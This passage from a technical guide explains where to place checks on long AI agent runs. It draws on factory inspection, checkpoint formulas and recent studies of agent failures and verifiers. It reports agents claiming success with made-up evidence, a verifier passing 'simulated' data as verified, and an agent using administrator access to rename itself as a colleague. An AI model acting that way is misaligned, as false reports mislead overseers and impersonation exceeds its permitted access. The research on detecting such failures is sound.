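Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was tested on whether it could spot failing runs as they happened. It read the opening steps of 600 runs, half of them failures, without knowing how they ended, and judged at several points whether failure was already locked in. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught 18.2% of failures when it knew only the task's name and 28.8% when it also had the main requirements. The median warning time before lock-in was zero, and it flagged fewer than 9% of failures before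 that point.

The requirements helped most with errors that looked normal without them. The catch rate rose from 3% to 22% for requirements the agent had ignored, but only from 38% to 42% for obstacles in the environment, which often show in the agent's behaviour. The false alarm rate on the early parts of successful runs was 2–3%. So this monitor would have rescued few runs, but it could have stopped some failing ones before they used many more steps.

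### Repeated work and diagnosis

Those extra steps add up, because few agents in the study stopped soon after lock-in. Zhao and colleagues sorted the failed runs by what the agent mostly did next:

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped soon | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Tried to repair the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
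| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that couldn't change the result | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents wasted the most steps when they misdiagnosed an error. They detected that something was wrong but kept making plausible repairs to things that weren't the cause. Errors were also common in successful runs, 71% of which recovered from at least one. A successful recovery took a median of five steps, compared with twelve for a failed attempt.

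Late diagnosis is also harder because the record may contain false claims. Agents fabricated success in 26% of failed runs, including runs where fabrication wasn't the main behaviour, and 84% of these fabrications began at or after lock-in.

In many cases, the record already contained the evidence needed for an earlier diagnosis. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and looked for anything in the record that contradicted the error before the run failed. They found such evidence in 68 runs (72%). In 41 of those runs no agent mentioned the evidence, in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on, and in seven an agent acted on it but the run still failed. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

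In the 88 runs where positions could be compared, the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median distance from the error to the failure was 67% of the run. In a 50-step run, these figures would put the error at about step 9 and the failure near step 43. A check at the end would come after more than 40 steps of suspect work, and a rollback to just before the error would keep only the first eight steps. The error appears so early partly because of how long failing runs continue, since each extra step at the end lowers the percentage.

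Repeating the work helps only if it goes differently the second time. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated the error. In those cases, cheap computing time doesn't help until somebody has diagnosed the error.

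These figures are rough. A language model, Claude, did all the annotation, and the researchers report no measure of agreement with human annotators. In 59% of the 88 runs, Claude's starting point for the error was within one step of the decisive step in existing human labels, which is the closest thing to a check. The runs also came from older multi-agent systems, such as Magentic-One and AG2's CaptainAgent, and the researchers didn't rerun them to see whether a restored state would have been enough.

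### Later work that inherits the error

An error does more damage when later tasks build on the faulty result. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, measured this with 73 programming tasks, each following one software feature through two to ten stages. In one task, the first stage adds a function that starts a job, and the second adds a function that calls the first function and waits for the job to finish. If the first function is wrong, the second may fail even if its own code is correct.

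Ten agents, including current ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, worked through each task in one session on their own code. Hidden tests checked every stage, but the agents never saw the results, and nobody repaired or rolled back a failed stage. On average, the agents passed 62.7% of first stages but completed 28.5% of whole features. Opus 5.5 did best on both measures, with 83.6% and 49.3%.

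Agents got a stage's new behaviour right 70.2% of the time after passing the previous stage, but only 22.6% of the time after failing it. Some of that gap could reflect harder tasks, so the researchers also compared agents on the same stage of the same task, where the rates were 72.6% and 29.0%. This comparison controls for task difficulty, but stronger agents were probably still more common among those that had passed the earlier stage.

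More direct evidence comes from the causes assigned to the failures. In 72.9% of failed later stages, the cause was wholly or partly a defect left over from an earlier stage. Three language models assigned the causes by majority vote, and a human reviewer who hadn't seen their labels agreed in all 90 sampled cases.

The agents gave no sign of detecting the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one. They repaired the error in 34 of the 50 stages where they did detect it, so detection was the main obstacle. The agents' own tests were little help, since the new behaviour was right only 24.5% of the time when those tests passed at the end of a stage that followed a failure.

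Once a run had failed a stage, an average of 85.1% of its remaining stages failed too. Only 14 of the 525 runs with a failed stage ended with a working feature. Later edits broke something that worked in just 7.3% of the runs in which every stage had passed its tests for new behaviour. These results make a good case for looking for faults before the next stage builds on them, but the FeatureArc researchers didn't measure how much a repair between stages would have helped.

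### Effects outside the run

Rolling back an agent's files doesn't unsend the messages it has sent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, by Wang and colleagues, describes a run in a simulated software company where the agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and waited for 81 turns until the run ended. The run made only two changes outside the agent's own state, the new account name and the message, and restoring the agent would leave both in place.

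Retrying a step can add to the damage. Many services give each request a key so that they can ignore duplicates. But an agent that returns to a saved state writes a new request, which may not match the old key. If the request was a payment, it could go through twice.

None of the 95 annotated runs changed an outside system, so they don't show how often agents do this. A designer has to estimate it from the tools the agent can use. An agent that edits a private copy of a repository can do little harm outside that copy, while one that can email customers may do most of its damage in a single step.

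### A rough estimate

For a single error, the four costs add up to

$$C = c\,n + D + W + pX.$$

Here $c$ is the cost of one agent step and $n$ is the number of steps to repeat. $D$ is the cost of diagnosis, and $W$ is the cost of changing any dependent work the team keeps. The last term is the chance $p$ that the error has an outside effect before anyone finds it, multiplied by the cost $X$ of that effect.

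Suppose an error enters a 46-step run at step 8 and nobody finds it until the end. At 5 cents a step, repeating the 39 steps from step 8 onward costs about 2 dollars. A maintainer who needs 20 minutes to find the cause, at 60 dollars an hour, adds 20 dollars. A 2% chance of an outside effect that costs 500 dollars to put right adds an expected 10 dollars. The rerun replaces the dependent work, so $W$ is zero and the total is about 32 dollars.

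If a check had found the same error at step 10, the agent would have repeated only three steps, for 15 cents. If diagnosis took five minutes and no outside effect was possible yet, the total would be about 5 dollars. Finding the error late costs an extra 27 dollars, less than 2 of which is for repeated steps.

If a model does the diagnosis for a few cents and the agent can't affect anything outside its workspace, repeated steps may be most of the cost, and finding an error late may be cheap enough to accept. A team that already labels where errors enter its runs can replace the guesses with measurements by also recording where a check found each error and how many minutes a person spent on it. With enough cases, the team can also check whether diagnosis takes longer as the gap between where an error enters and where it is found grows.

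## Calculating how far apart the checks should be

Checks placed close together limit how much work an agent has to repeat after an error, but they can easily cost more than the work itself. *A survey of inspection strategy and sensor distribution studies* (Mandroli, Shrivastava and Ding, 2006) describes the same trade-off in factories. A factory that inspects only finished products spends little on inspection, but scrapping a finished product is expensive. Inspecting partly built products costs much more, but the factory throws away less when it finds a defect.

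### Inspection on a production line

Lindsay and Bishop (1964) founded this line of research with *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*. They model a factory as a serial line, in which every product goes through the same stages in the same order. At each stage, a constant share of the products becomes defective. The factory can inspect any fraction of the products, its inspections are always right, and it scraps the defective products it finds. The problem is to choose the fraction to inspect at each stage that minimizes the total cost.

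If every escaped defect costs a fixed amount, the cheapest plan at each stage is to inspect every product or none. Suppose a factory spends 1 dollar to inspect a product and loses 30 dollars when a defect escapes, and 5% of its products are defective. Each inspection then saves 1.50 dollars on average, for a net gain of 50 cents. That gain is the same whether the factory already inspects 10% of its products or 90%, so it should inspect them all. At a defect rate of 2%, each inspection would lose 40 cents on average, so the factory should inspect none.

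This leaves only 1,024 plans worth considering for a line with ten stages, and Lindsay and Bishop found the best one with dynamic programming, which solves a problem one stage at a time.

Raz surveyed the field in 1986, and Mandroli and colleagues later updated the survey. Of the 58 papers they classified, 54 assumed a fixed cost per inspection, and 32 assumed that inspections are free of errors. *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*, by Eppen and Hurst (1974), is one of the papers that allow for inspection errors. It found that even with these errors, a stage usually has one range of conditions in which inspection is worthwhile and another in which it isn't.

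### Deming's rule

The statistician W. Edwards Deming made the all-or-nothing result into a rule that a manager can apply with one division. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) sets it out for parts arriving from a supplier. If $p$ is the share of parts that are defective, the factory should inspect every part when

$$p > \frac{\text{cost of inspecting one part}}{\text{cost of letting one defect through}}$$

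and none when $p$ is lower. In one of Deming's examples, a television maker paid 30 cents to test each circuit, and repairing a finished set with a bad circuit cost 30 dollars. The break-even defect rate was 1%, but the actual rate was 0.015%. The company tested every circuit anyway and lost almost 18 dollars on each set, which had 60 circuits. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for 25 cents or correct a mistake later for 500 dollars. Its error rate of 0.1% was twice the break-even rate, so it should have checked every transaction.

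The rule assumes that the factory tests every finished product, and that a product fails if and only if one of its parts is defective. It also requires a stable defect rate. Papadakis found that the rule works between the steps of a process as well as for incoming parts, but only if the manufacturer monitors the process continuously and excludes batches made while it was out of control. The cost of an escaped defect is often the hardest number to find. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017), a post on Michel Baudin's blog, calls the formula logically sound but points out that most of this cost is damage to a company's reputation, which is hard to quantify.

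A designer can use the rule to decide whether a single check during an agent run is better than waiting for the end. In the earlier example with the maintainer, finding an error at the end of a run instead of two steps after it occurred cost an extra 27 dollars. If a check costs 25 cents, it is worth running when its chance of finding an error is above about 0.9%.

But the rule doesn't determine how many checks to have. If another check is due two steps later, an error missed now wastes two more steps of work, not 27 dollars. Unlike a factory check, one check on an agent can also cover many steps. A test suite run after step 20 tests the combined result of all 20, while testing one circuit doesn't show whether the next one works.

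### A spacing rule for agent runs

A rule for spacing checks requires that an error do more harm the further away the next check is. Suppose that an agent makes an error at each step with probability $e$, and that a check takes as much work as $c$ steps. For now, we assume that the check catches every error and never rejects correct work. After a failed check, the agent returns to the last state that passed and redoes the steps since then.

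An interval of $k$ steps is free of errors with probability $(1-e)^k$, so the agent needs $1/(1-e)^k$ attempts on average. Each attempt costs $k$ steps of work and one check. The expected cost of getting through the interval is therefore

$$\frac{k+c}{(1-e)^k}.$$

Dividing by $k$ gives the cost per step of finished work. When errors are rare, this is roughly

$$1 + \frac{c}{k} + ek.$$

The second term is the cost of the check spread over the interval. The third is repeated work, since an error enters with probability $e$ at each step and costs about $k$ steps to redo. As $k$ grows, the cost of checking falls and the cost of repeated work rises. Their sum is lowest when they are equal, which happens at

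$$k \approx \sqrt{\frac{c}{e}}.$$

The exact best interval is about $c/2$ steps shorter than the square root. With $c = 5$ and $e = 0.01$, the square root is 22.4 and the best interval is 20 steps.

These are the expected costs of a 100-step task when a check costs five steps:

| When the agent's work is checked | Cost at $e = 0.01$ | Cost at $e = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 606 | 601 |
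| Every 20 steps | 153 | 128 |
| Every 50 steps | 182 | 116 |
| Only at the end | 287 | 116 |

Checking every step takes by far the most work, because 100 checks take as much work as 500 steps even if nothing goes wrong. Reducing the error rate tenfold hardly changes this, but it does change how the other plans compare. The best interval for the better agent is about 68 steps, so one check halfway through a 100-step task saves almost nothing. Checks can be further apart for better agents, but the interval grows only with the square root of the improvement, so an agent with a quarter as many errors should have checks about twice as far apart.

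Short runs need only a check at the end. At $e = 0.01$ and $c = 5$, a second check saves steps once a run is longer than about 28 steps. For a bug-fixing run of 46 steps, the total is 71 steps with one check in the middle and one at the end, compared with 81 with a single check at the end.

The amount of work a check takes matters as much as the error rate. A syntax check might take a tenth as much work as a step. At $e = 0.01$, running it after every step of the 100-step task brings the total to the equivalent of 111 steps, slightly above the minimum of about 106, so code checks this small can run after every step. Asking a person to confirm the work can take the equivalent of hundreds of steps, so the same trade-off leads to far fewer checks.

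Rough estimates are enough to use the rule. In the example with $e = 0.01$, five evenly spaced checks are best, but any number from three to eight keeps the total steps within about 5% of the minimum. If the designer believes the error rate is 2% when it is really 1%, the rule gives an interval of about 13 steps and the task takes about 158 steps instead of 153.

Equal intervals are best when the error rate is constant. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, also arrives at even spacing for inspections that help a system learn from final outcomes. Many runs have stages with different error rates. For these, the designer can use the method in *Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort* (White, 1969), which treats placing inspections as finding the shortest route. Each possible checkpoint is like a town, and the length of the road between two towns is the expected cost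 of the interval between them. The shortest route from the start of the run to its end passes through the best places for checks.

Suppose that the first 20 steps of a 100-step task each have a 3% chance of error, and the other 80 each have a 0.5% chance. With two checks in the first stage and three in the second, the total work is about 149 steps, compared with 157 for a check every 20 steps. Adjusting the spacing to each stage's error rate saves some work, but much less than moving from a check at every step to one every 20.

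### Errors that stop the job and errors that stay hidden

People who run long computer jobs have a similar problem. They save the state of the job from time to time, so that a crash doesn't send it back to the beginning, but each save takes time. In 1974 Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, derived the best time between saves:

$$T = \sqrt{2\,\delta M}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the time one save takes and $M$ is the average time between failures. An IBM computer that Young knew took 15 seconds to save and failed about every 14.7 hours, so the best interval between saves was 21 minutes. According to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), researchers and practitioners have used the formula for fifty years.

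An agent that makes errors at rate $e$ averages $1/e$ steps between them, so Young's formula would put the saves $\sqrt{2c/e}$ steps apart. The rule for agents has no 2 because their errors can stay hidden. Young assumed that the operator notices a failure immediately. *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (Daly, 2006) explains that a failure happens, on average, about halfway through an interval, so it wastes half an interval of work. An agent that makes a hidden error carries on until the next check, so the whole interval is lost no matter when the error occurred.

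Intervals should therefore be about 1.4 times shorter when errors are hidden. With $c = 5$ and $e = 0.01$, Young's formula gives 32 steps and the simple rule for agents gives 22. Most agent runs have both kinds of failure, since a tool can crash and a wrong assumption can go unnoticed. Saving the state without checking it protects only against crashes, because the saved copy may already contain a hidden error.

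Daly derived a more accurate formula for crashes. When $\delta$ is less than $2M$, the best interval is close to

$$\sqrt{2\delta M}\left[1 + \frac{1}{3}\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{2M}} + \frac{1}{9}\cdot\frac{\delta}{2M}\right] - \delta.$$

Daly's correction to Young's formula is small unless failures are very frequent. If a save takes five minutes and a failure occurs every 15 minutes, Young's formula gives an interval of about 12 minutes between saves, and Daly's gives about 9. A job that uses Daly's formula takes less than 0.2% longer than one that uses the exact optimum, and the simplest version of his formula adds at most about 4.4%.

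Daly also found that the time needed to restart after a crash doesn't affect the best interval, because changing the interval hardly changes the number of crashes. Much the same is true of the cost of diagnosing an agent's error, provided that cost doesn't grow with delay. In the 100-step example with $e = 0.01$, the expected number of failed checks is 1.0 with a check at every step, 1.1 with a check every 20 steps and 1.7 with a check only at the end. If each failure takes 20 dollars of a maintainer's time, the price of 400 steps at 5 cents each, the total costs rise to the equivalent of about 1,010, 598 and 980 steps. Checking every 20 steps is still the cheapest of the three, and checking every ten would save only about nine steps more.

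Some computer systems save state at several levels, with quick copies for minor failures and slower, safer ones for serious failures. *Towards Optimal Multi-Level Checkpointing* (Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues, 2017) extends the Young and Daly formulas to these systems, giving each level its own failure rate and saving time. An agent's checks can also be split into levels, with a different interval for each. If the agent makes a syntax error in 1% of steps and a syntax check takes a tenth as long as a step, the rule for hidden errors puts those checks about three steps apart. If the agent misreads its instructions in 0.2% of steps and a review that can detect this takes as long as ten steps, the reviews should be about 70 steps apart.

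### Checks that make mistakes

Real checks miss errors and reject sound work. Let $q$ be the catch rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, and write $a = (1-e)^k$ for the chance that an interval is free of errors. The interval passes its check with probability

$$P = a(1-f) + (1-a)(1-q).$$

The first part covers sound work that doesn't trigger a false alarm, and the second covers faulty work that the check misses. The expected cost of the interval is now $(k+c)/P$. An interval that passes is sound with probability $a(1-f)/P$, and the finished run is correct only if every interval is sound.

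With $e = 0.01$, $c = 5$, a catch rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the 100-step task comes out like this:

| When the agent's work is checked | Expected cost in steps | Chance of a correct run | Cost per correct run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100 | 37% | 273 |
| Every step | 636 | 73% | 874 |
| Every 20 steps | 150 | 71% | 211 |
| Only at the end | 195 | 65% | 302 |

Two of these plans take fewer steps than they did with a perfect verifier. Checking at the end took 287 steps before and takes 195 now, because the weaker verifier accepts faulty runs that a perfect one would have sent back. The last column corrects for this by dividing the number of steps by the chance of a correct run. It leaves out any harm from incorrect runs, so the first row makes working without checks look better than it usually is.

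The three plans with checks differ much more in the amount of work they take than in reliability. In each, an error usually faces only one check, which misses it 30% of the time. The single check at the end is somewhat less reliable because 63% of the runs that reach it contain an error. Each time it rejects a run, the agent tries again, and the new attempt may contain an error that gets through. With a check every 20 steps, only 18% of the intervals contain an error.

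A better verifier improves reliability more than frequent checks do. Checking every step instead of every 20 steps raises the chance of a correct run by two percentage points and adds 486 steps. Keeping the 20-step interval and increasing the catch rate from 70% to 90% raises that chance from 71% to 89%, and adds only seven steps if the better verifier takes no more compute to run.

False alarms raise the cost of the run but barely change the best interval between checks. If the checks catch every error, a 5% false alarm rate adds about 5% to the cost at any spacing. More frequent checks produce more false alarms, but the agent has less work to redo after each one.

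### When the assumptions are wrong

The formulas rest on several assumptions that real runs often break:

| Assumption | How it can fail | Where the checks should move |
|---|---|---|
| The error rate is constant | Errors become more common late in a run | Closer together near the end |
| Retries are independent | The agent makes the same error again | Closer together, with a limit on retries |
| The agent redoes the whole interval | The agent repairs only the faulty part | Further apart |
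| Later checks never catch a missed error | Later checks test the earlier work again | Towards several checks instead of one |
| A check costs the same for any interval | The cost grows with the amount of work | Closer together |
| The catch rate is the same for any interval | Some faults appear only when parts are combined | Further apart |

The spacing rule can work fairly well when the error rate changes during a run. If errors become twice as common in the second half, the interval there should be about 30% shorter. The rate $e$ should include only errors that would still be there at the next check, not those the agent soon repairs by itself. If an agent makes errors at 3% of steps but quickly repairs five out of six, $e$ is 0.5%. Checks that take as much work as five steps should then be about 30 steps apart instead of about ten.

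The assumption that retries are independent is probably the least realistic one. If the agent has misread its instructions, it may repeat the same fault on every attempt, and a run with no limit on retries would never end. With a limit of three attempts, such a fault wastes 18 steps if a check follows every step, 75 if checks are 20 steps apart, and 315 if the only check is at the end. False alarms can repeat too, since a test that is too strict will reject the same correct patch every time.

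The model also treats a missed error as permanent, although a test suite at the end of a run may catch a fault that an earlier check missed. Suppose the work goes through a check every 20 steps and a final check on the whole result, all with the same catch rate and false alarm rate. If the final check misses errors independently of the earlier checks, and the agent starts again from the beginning whenever the work fails that check, the chance of a correct run rises from 71% to 89%. The work required rises from 150 steps to about 204. A final check that reuses the earlier checks' prompt and evidence would add less, because it would tend to miss the same errors.

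If a model has to read all the work it checks, the amount of reading is about the same whether it checks the steps one at a time or 20 at once. Waiting saves only the fixed overhead of each check, such as the time needed to set up a test environment. It also lets a check find faults that no single step shows, as in the timestamp example.

The formulas include only the cost of computing, so we can't use them to decide when to check payments, emails and other actions that nobody can undo.

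### When checks and work share one budget

So far, the resources for checking have been separate from those for the work. If a run has a fixed number of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), checks leave fewer tokens for the task, which may cause more errors. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) includes this effect in a model of a task that passes along a chain of agents. Each agent does one step, then writes a summary for the next agent, which starts with a fresh context.

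After the first step, every agent has the same budget $b$, which has to cover four things:

$$b = o + b_g + o_v + b_r.$$

The summary takes $o$ tokens, the work $b_g$, the verifier $o_v$ and a single retry $b_r$. The model sets aside the tokens for the retry even if the agent turns out not to need one. If the agent fails at its step with probability $e$, the step is still wrong after the check and the retry with probability

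$$T = e(1-q') + e\,q'\,e_r.$$

Here $e_r$ is the chance that the retry also fails. The effective catch rate $q'$ is the verifier's ordinary catch rate multiplied by the chance that the verifier doesn't share the cause of the agent's failure. If both misread the instructions in the same way, the check won't catch the error. The verifier in this model never rejects sound work.

A check is worthwhile if the final failure rate $T$ is no higher than it would be if the agent used the verifier's and the retry's tokens for the work instead. Suppose the agent would fail at 4% of steps with those extra tokens. The verifier catches 70% of ordinary failures but has a 20% chance of sharing a failure's cause and missing it, so its overall catch rate $q'$ is 56%. If 30% of retries fail, the check and the retry together remove about 39% of failures. The check is therefore worthwhile as long as the agent's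 first attempts fail at no more than 6.6% of steps. If having fewer tokens for the work raises the first-attempt failure rate from 4% to 5%, the final rate is 3.0% and the check is worthwhile. If it raises the rate to 7%, the final rate is 4.3% and the tokens would be better used for the work.

Anchan and Sen didn't test this part of the model. Their main experiment had no verifier and measured only the effect of handing work to a fresh agent. A small open model, gpt-oss-20b, kept the running balance of a ledger, either in one growing conversation or with a fresh agent taking over every five transactions, using a written note from the previous one. In the single conversation, the share of transactions it got wrong rose from 2.7% when the context was under 2,000 tokens to 71% when it was over 36,000. The chain of fresh agents reached the right final balance on 64% of 20-transaction ledgers,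 compared with 49% for the single agent. On 100-transaction ledgers, the figures were 10% and 0%.

For an agent like this one, a constant error rate is a poor assumption, and a milestone gate that also starts a fresh context could lower the error rate as well as catch errors. The best distance between handoffs follows another square root. If a handoff adds $h$ to the chance of failure, and each further step in the same context raises the failure rate by $s$, an agent should do about

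$$\sqrt{\frac{2h}{s}}$$

steps before handing over. This has the same form as Young's formula, with the handoff in the place of the save. The measurements from the ledger task gave 4.8 transactions, close to the five that Anchan and Sen had chosen beforehand. But they didn't try other intervals in the chain, and their estimate of $h$ was so uncertain that it could have been zero.

The model can also guide where to put a limited number of checks. If all the checks are equally good, each removes the most failures where the agent's failure rate is highest, which is late in a long context or just before a handoff. Anchan and Sen expect a verifier with a fresh context to be less likely to share the agent's mistakes than an agent checking itself in the same conversation. That would make checks at handoffs even more valuable, but they call this plausible but not established. A designer could test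 it by running the same verifier prompt on the same work, once in a fresh context and once in the agent's own conversation, and comparing the catch rates.

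## Checking only the finished output

The spacing formulas favour a single check at the end when runs are short or errors are rare. A final check also measures what the user asked for. Someone who reports the timestamp bug wants working timestamps, which a test of the finished patch can confirm, and doesn't care in what order the agent opened the files. A check on one step measures something that usually, but not always, goes with a good result.

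Many tasks can also be done well in several ways. A checker that reviews each step has to judge an action before its outcome is known, so it may reject an unusual approach that would have worked. Emadi gives two examples where only the whole can be judged: a proof step that looks irregular but may be valid in context, and a component that a factory can test only after assembly.

Agents also fix some of their own mistakes, as they did in most of the successful command-line runs that Zhao and colleagues studied. Stopping every run at its first error would have ended those runs before they succeeded, while a final check is unaffected by errors the agent has already fixed. Finally, a finished artifact can often be run. For example, a complete patch can be tested with the full test suite, while a partial one may not compile.

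### Tasks that suit a final check

Checking only the final output is enough when a test can settle whether the result is right and a failed attempt does no harm outside the run. It also helps if repeating the work takes little time or compute. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) contrasts reports with code and mathematics, where unit tests and proof checkers give direct feedback. Checking a report may mean tracing claims to their sources, recomputing figures and interpreting requirements spread over several files.

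| Task | Test of the finished result | Is a final check enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof in a formal language | A proof checker examines every inference | Yes, if the formal statement matches the question |
| Bug fix in a private copy of the code | The test suite | Usually, if the tests cover the intended behaviour |
| Financial spreadsheet | Recalculation from the source data | Partly, since the agent may have misread what a figure should include |
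| Research report | Tracing each claim to its source | Only if someone has time to trace the claims |
| Refunds to customers | Comparing payments with the refund rules | No, because the money has already gone out |

The simplest procedure is to test one output and accept or reject it. The verifier should start from a clean copy of the environment, since a patch may pass only because the agent installed a package during the run.

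Office documents need more specific checks. Zhang and colleagues wrote a library of eighteen short guides for their verifier, some with scripts. One script shows a workbook's formulas beside its stored values, and another opens a delivered web page in a browser. Other checks are procedures, such as confirming that a growth rate covers the years in its label. Reading the document alone won't reveal omissions, so the verifier has to list everything the task asks for and look for each item.

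### Choosing among several finished runs

A more expensive procedure is to run the agent several times on the same task and submit the best result. If each run succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $N$ runs succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

Real runs are far from independent. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, ran GPT-5.5 five times on each task in Terminal-Bench V2, and 83.1% of the runs succeeded. If the runs were independent, at least one of the five would be expected to succeed on more than 99.9% of tasks. In fact, at least one succeeded on only 92.1%, because failures cluster on the hard tasks. Choosing among the five runs can therefore give a success rate of at most 92.1%, and reaching it requires picking a successful run whenever there is one.

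Kwok and colleagues do this by having a model read two complete trajectories and score each from 1 to 20. An ordinary model judge outputs its most likely score. Their method uses the probability $p_g$ that the model assigns to each score $g$, and takes the average:

$$R = \sum_{g=1}^{20} p_g\, g.$$

If the model gives a 60% probability to a score of 18 and 40% to a score of 12, the judge outputs 18, while this method gives the weighted average, 15.6. It then averages the scores over eight repeats and three criteria: whether the run met the task's requirements, whether the output has the right format, and whether the logs are free of errors.

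The finer scores mostly help by breaking ties. In one example, two runs had each made a slow database query faster, but only one had confirmed on the real database that the new query returned the same data. A judge using a five-point scale preferred the correct run in 12 of 100 trials and tied the two in the other 88. Tossing a coin to break those ties would have put the correct run ahead in about 56 trials. The averaged 20-point scores put it ahead in 77 and the faulty run ahead in 23. Both final queries ran faster, so the useful evidence here was in the trajectory, which the judge checked after the run along with the output.

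Comparing every pair in a pool of 20 runs takes 190 comparisons. To save some of these, Kwok and colleagues first arrange the runs in a random ring and compare neighbours, then compare every run with the $k$ leaders. This takes

$$N + k(N-k) + \frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

comparisons, or 74 for 20 runs and three leaders. For five runs and two leaders it takes 12, which is more than the ten needed to compare every pair, so the shortcut only helps with large pools.

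Selection raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5% on Terminal-Bench V2 and from 70.2% to 73.3% on MedAgentBench, a set of tasks in a simulated medical records system, with five runs per task on each. On SWE-bench Verified, with one run from each of three models, the rate rose from 76.1% to 78.2%. The best of those models scored 76.8% by itself, so selection gained 1.4 points over using that model alone but required three runs instead of one.

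### When all the runs agree

Comparing several runs of the same task can't expose a mistake they all share. Zhang and colleagues studied this on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, law and consulting tasks, using ten runs of Claude Opus 4.8 per task. When all ten runs gave the same value, it was wrong 34% of the time. When they disagreed, at least one run was right in 74% of cases, but the most common answer was right in only 47%, so a majority vote would discard many correct answers.

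VeriHarness gives the model that produced the runs a workspace with the results of all ten, the source files and tools for checking the results. One copy of the model looks for disagreements between the runs and settles them from the evidence. Another copy, without access to the first one's notes, looks for errors in what the runs agree on. A third then picks the best run and can correct it using what the first two found.

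Suppose three runs have to report a company's 2025 revenue. Two give 100 million dollars, taken from a draft, and the third gives 120 million dollars, taken from the final report. The first copy checks the version history and finds that the final report replaced the draft, so 120 million is right. The second checks the currency, which all three runs gave as dollars, and finds that the figures are in euros.

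Zhang and colleagues tested this on five sets of office and coding tasks, again with ten runs per task. The table gives average scores on the benchmarks' own scales:

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier | 49.5 | 51.2 |
| Model with the same tools but no set procedure | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, selection only | 51.6 | 53.7 |
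| VeriHarness, selection and correction | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Best run in each pool | 62.7 | 63.1 |

VeriHarness beat the other methods on every benchmark, but selection alone captured less than a third of the possible gain. Most of the gain from selection came when the runs disagreed. On APEX-Agents with Opus, selection added 6.1 points in those cases and 0.6 when the runs gave the same answer. The copy that challenged shared answers never rejected a correct one, but it missed many wrong ones. In about 70% of those misses, it had confirmed a correct intermediate result but overlooked a later mistake.

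Removing the library of guides also lowered the Opus score with corrections, from 56.1 to 53.8. When Opus revised the library using graded failures, scores on unseen tasks rose by 6.8 points on APEX-Agents and 3.7 on SpreadsheetBench 2. A team can do the same with its own rejected work, as long as it tests the new checks on different tasks.

### The cost of the extra runs

Selecting a run with VeriHarness cost $1.44 per task with Gemini 3.5 Flash and $3.92 with Opus. Correcting the selected run cost about three times as much. Zhang and colleagues calculate that LLM-as-a-Verifier cost about ten times as much as VeriHarness selection with Flash and twice as much with Opus. Part of this difference comes from discounts for text that a model has already read. Without them, VeriHarness selection would cost $5.40 with Flash and $13.06 with Opus.

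These figures exclude the cost of producing the candidates, which is the largest expense. The full pool of about 26,000 runs cost over $100,000, or roughly $4 a run and $40 for the ten runs on each task. A team that went from one run to ten runs plus a selection step would pay more than ten times as much for an average gain of about four points. That may be worthwhile for a bank's financial model, but it isn't for routine work.

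Every method in the comparison received the same ten runs, so the results don't show whether the money would be better spent on checks during a single run. The runs can happen in parallel, so the team waits only for the slowest run and the selection. The runs must also have no outside effects, such as emailing a supplier, because the supplier would get ten emails whichever run the team keeps.

### Learning from results alone

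A related question is whether a system can learn which steps are good if it only ever finds out how whole runs ended. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that it can, under certain conditions, without needing vastly more data. They consider a fixed set of recorded runs in which each step earns a reward, but the learner sees only the total. The learner finds step rewards that add up to the recorded totals, then trains as if it had observed them. When it uses these rewards to estimate how well a new strategy would do, the error is at most about

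$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of runs, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of possible reward functions and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. $C$ measures how well the recorded runs cover the new strategy. For each action in each state, compare how often the new strategy takes it with how often the recorded runs did; $C$ is the largest of these ratios. If $C$ stays the same, doubling the length of the runs requires at most about eight times as many of them. "Equivalent up to polynomial factors" means that learning from totals may take more data, but the amount doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the run.

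The proof relies on different runs passing through the same state. Their beginnings and endings then occur in many combinations, so if the learner assigns too much reward to a beginning, some of its predicted totals will be wrong. An agent rarely returns to exactly the same state, because its state usually includes everything it has read and done.

Suppose a task has 20 steps with two choices at each, and the choices in the recorded runs were random. A new strategy always takes the first choice. If both choices at each step lead to the same next state, $C$ is 2. If the state includes the whole history, $C$ is $2^{20}$, or about a million. Jia and colleagues note that the second case applies when a language model's state is all the text so far, and their advantage then disappears.

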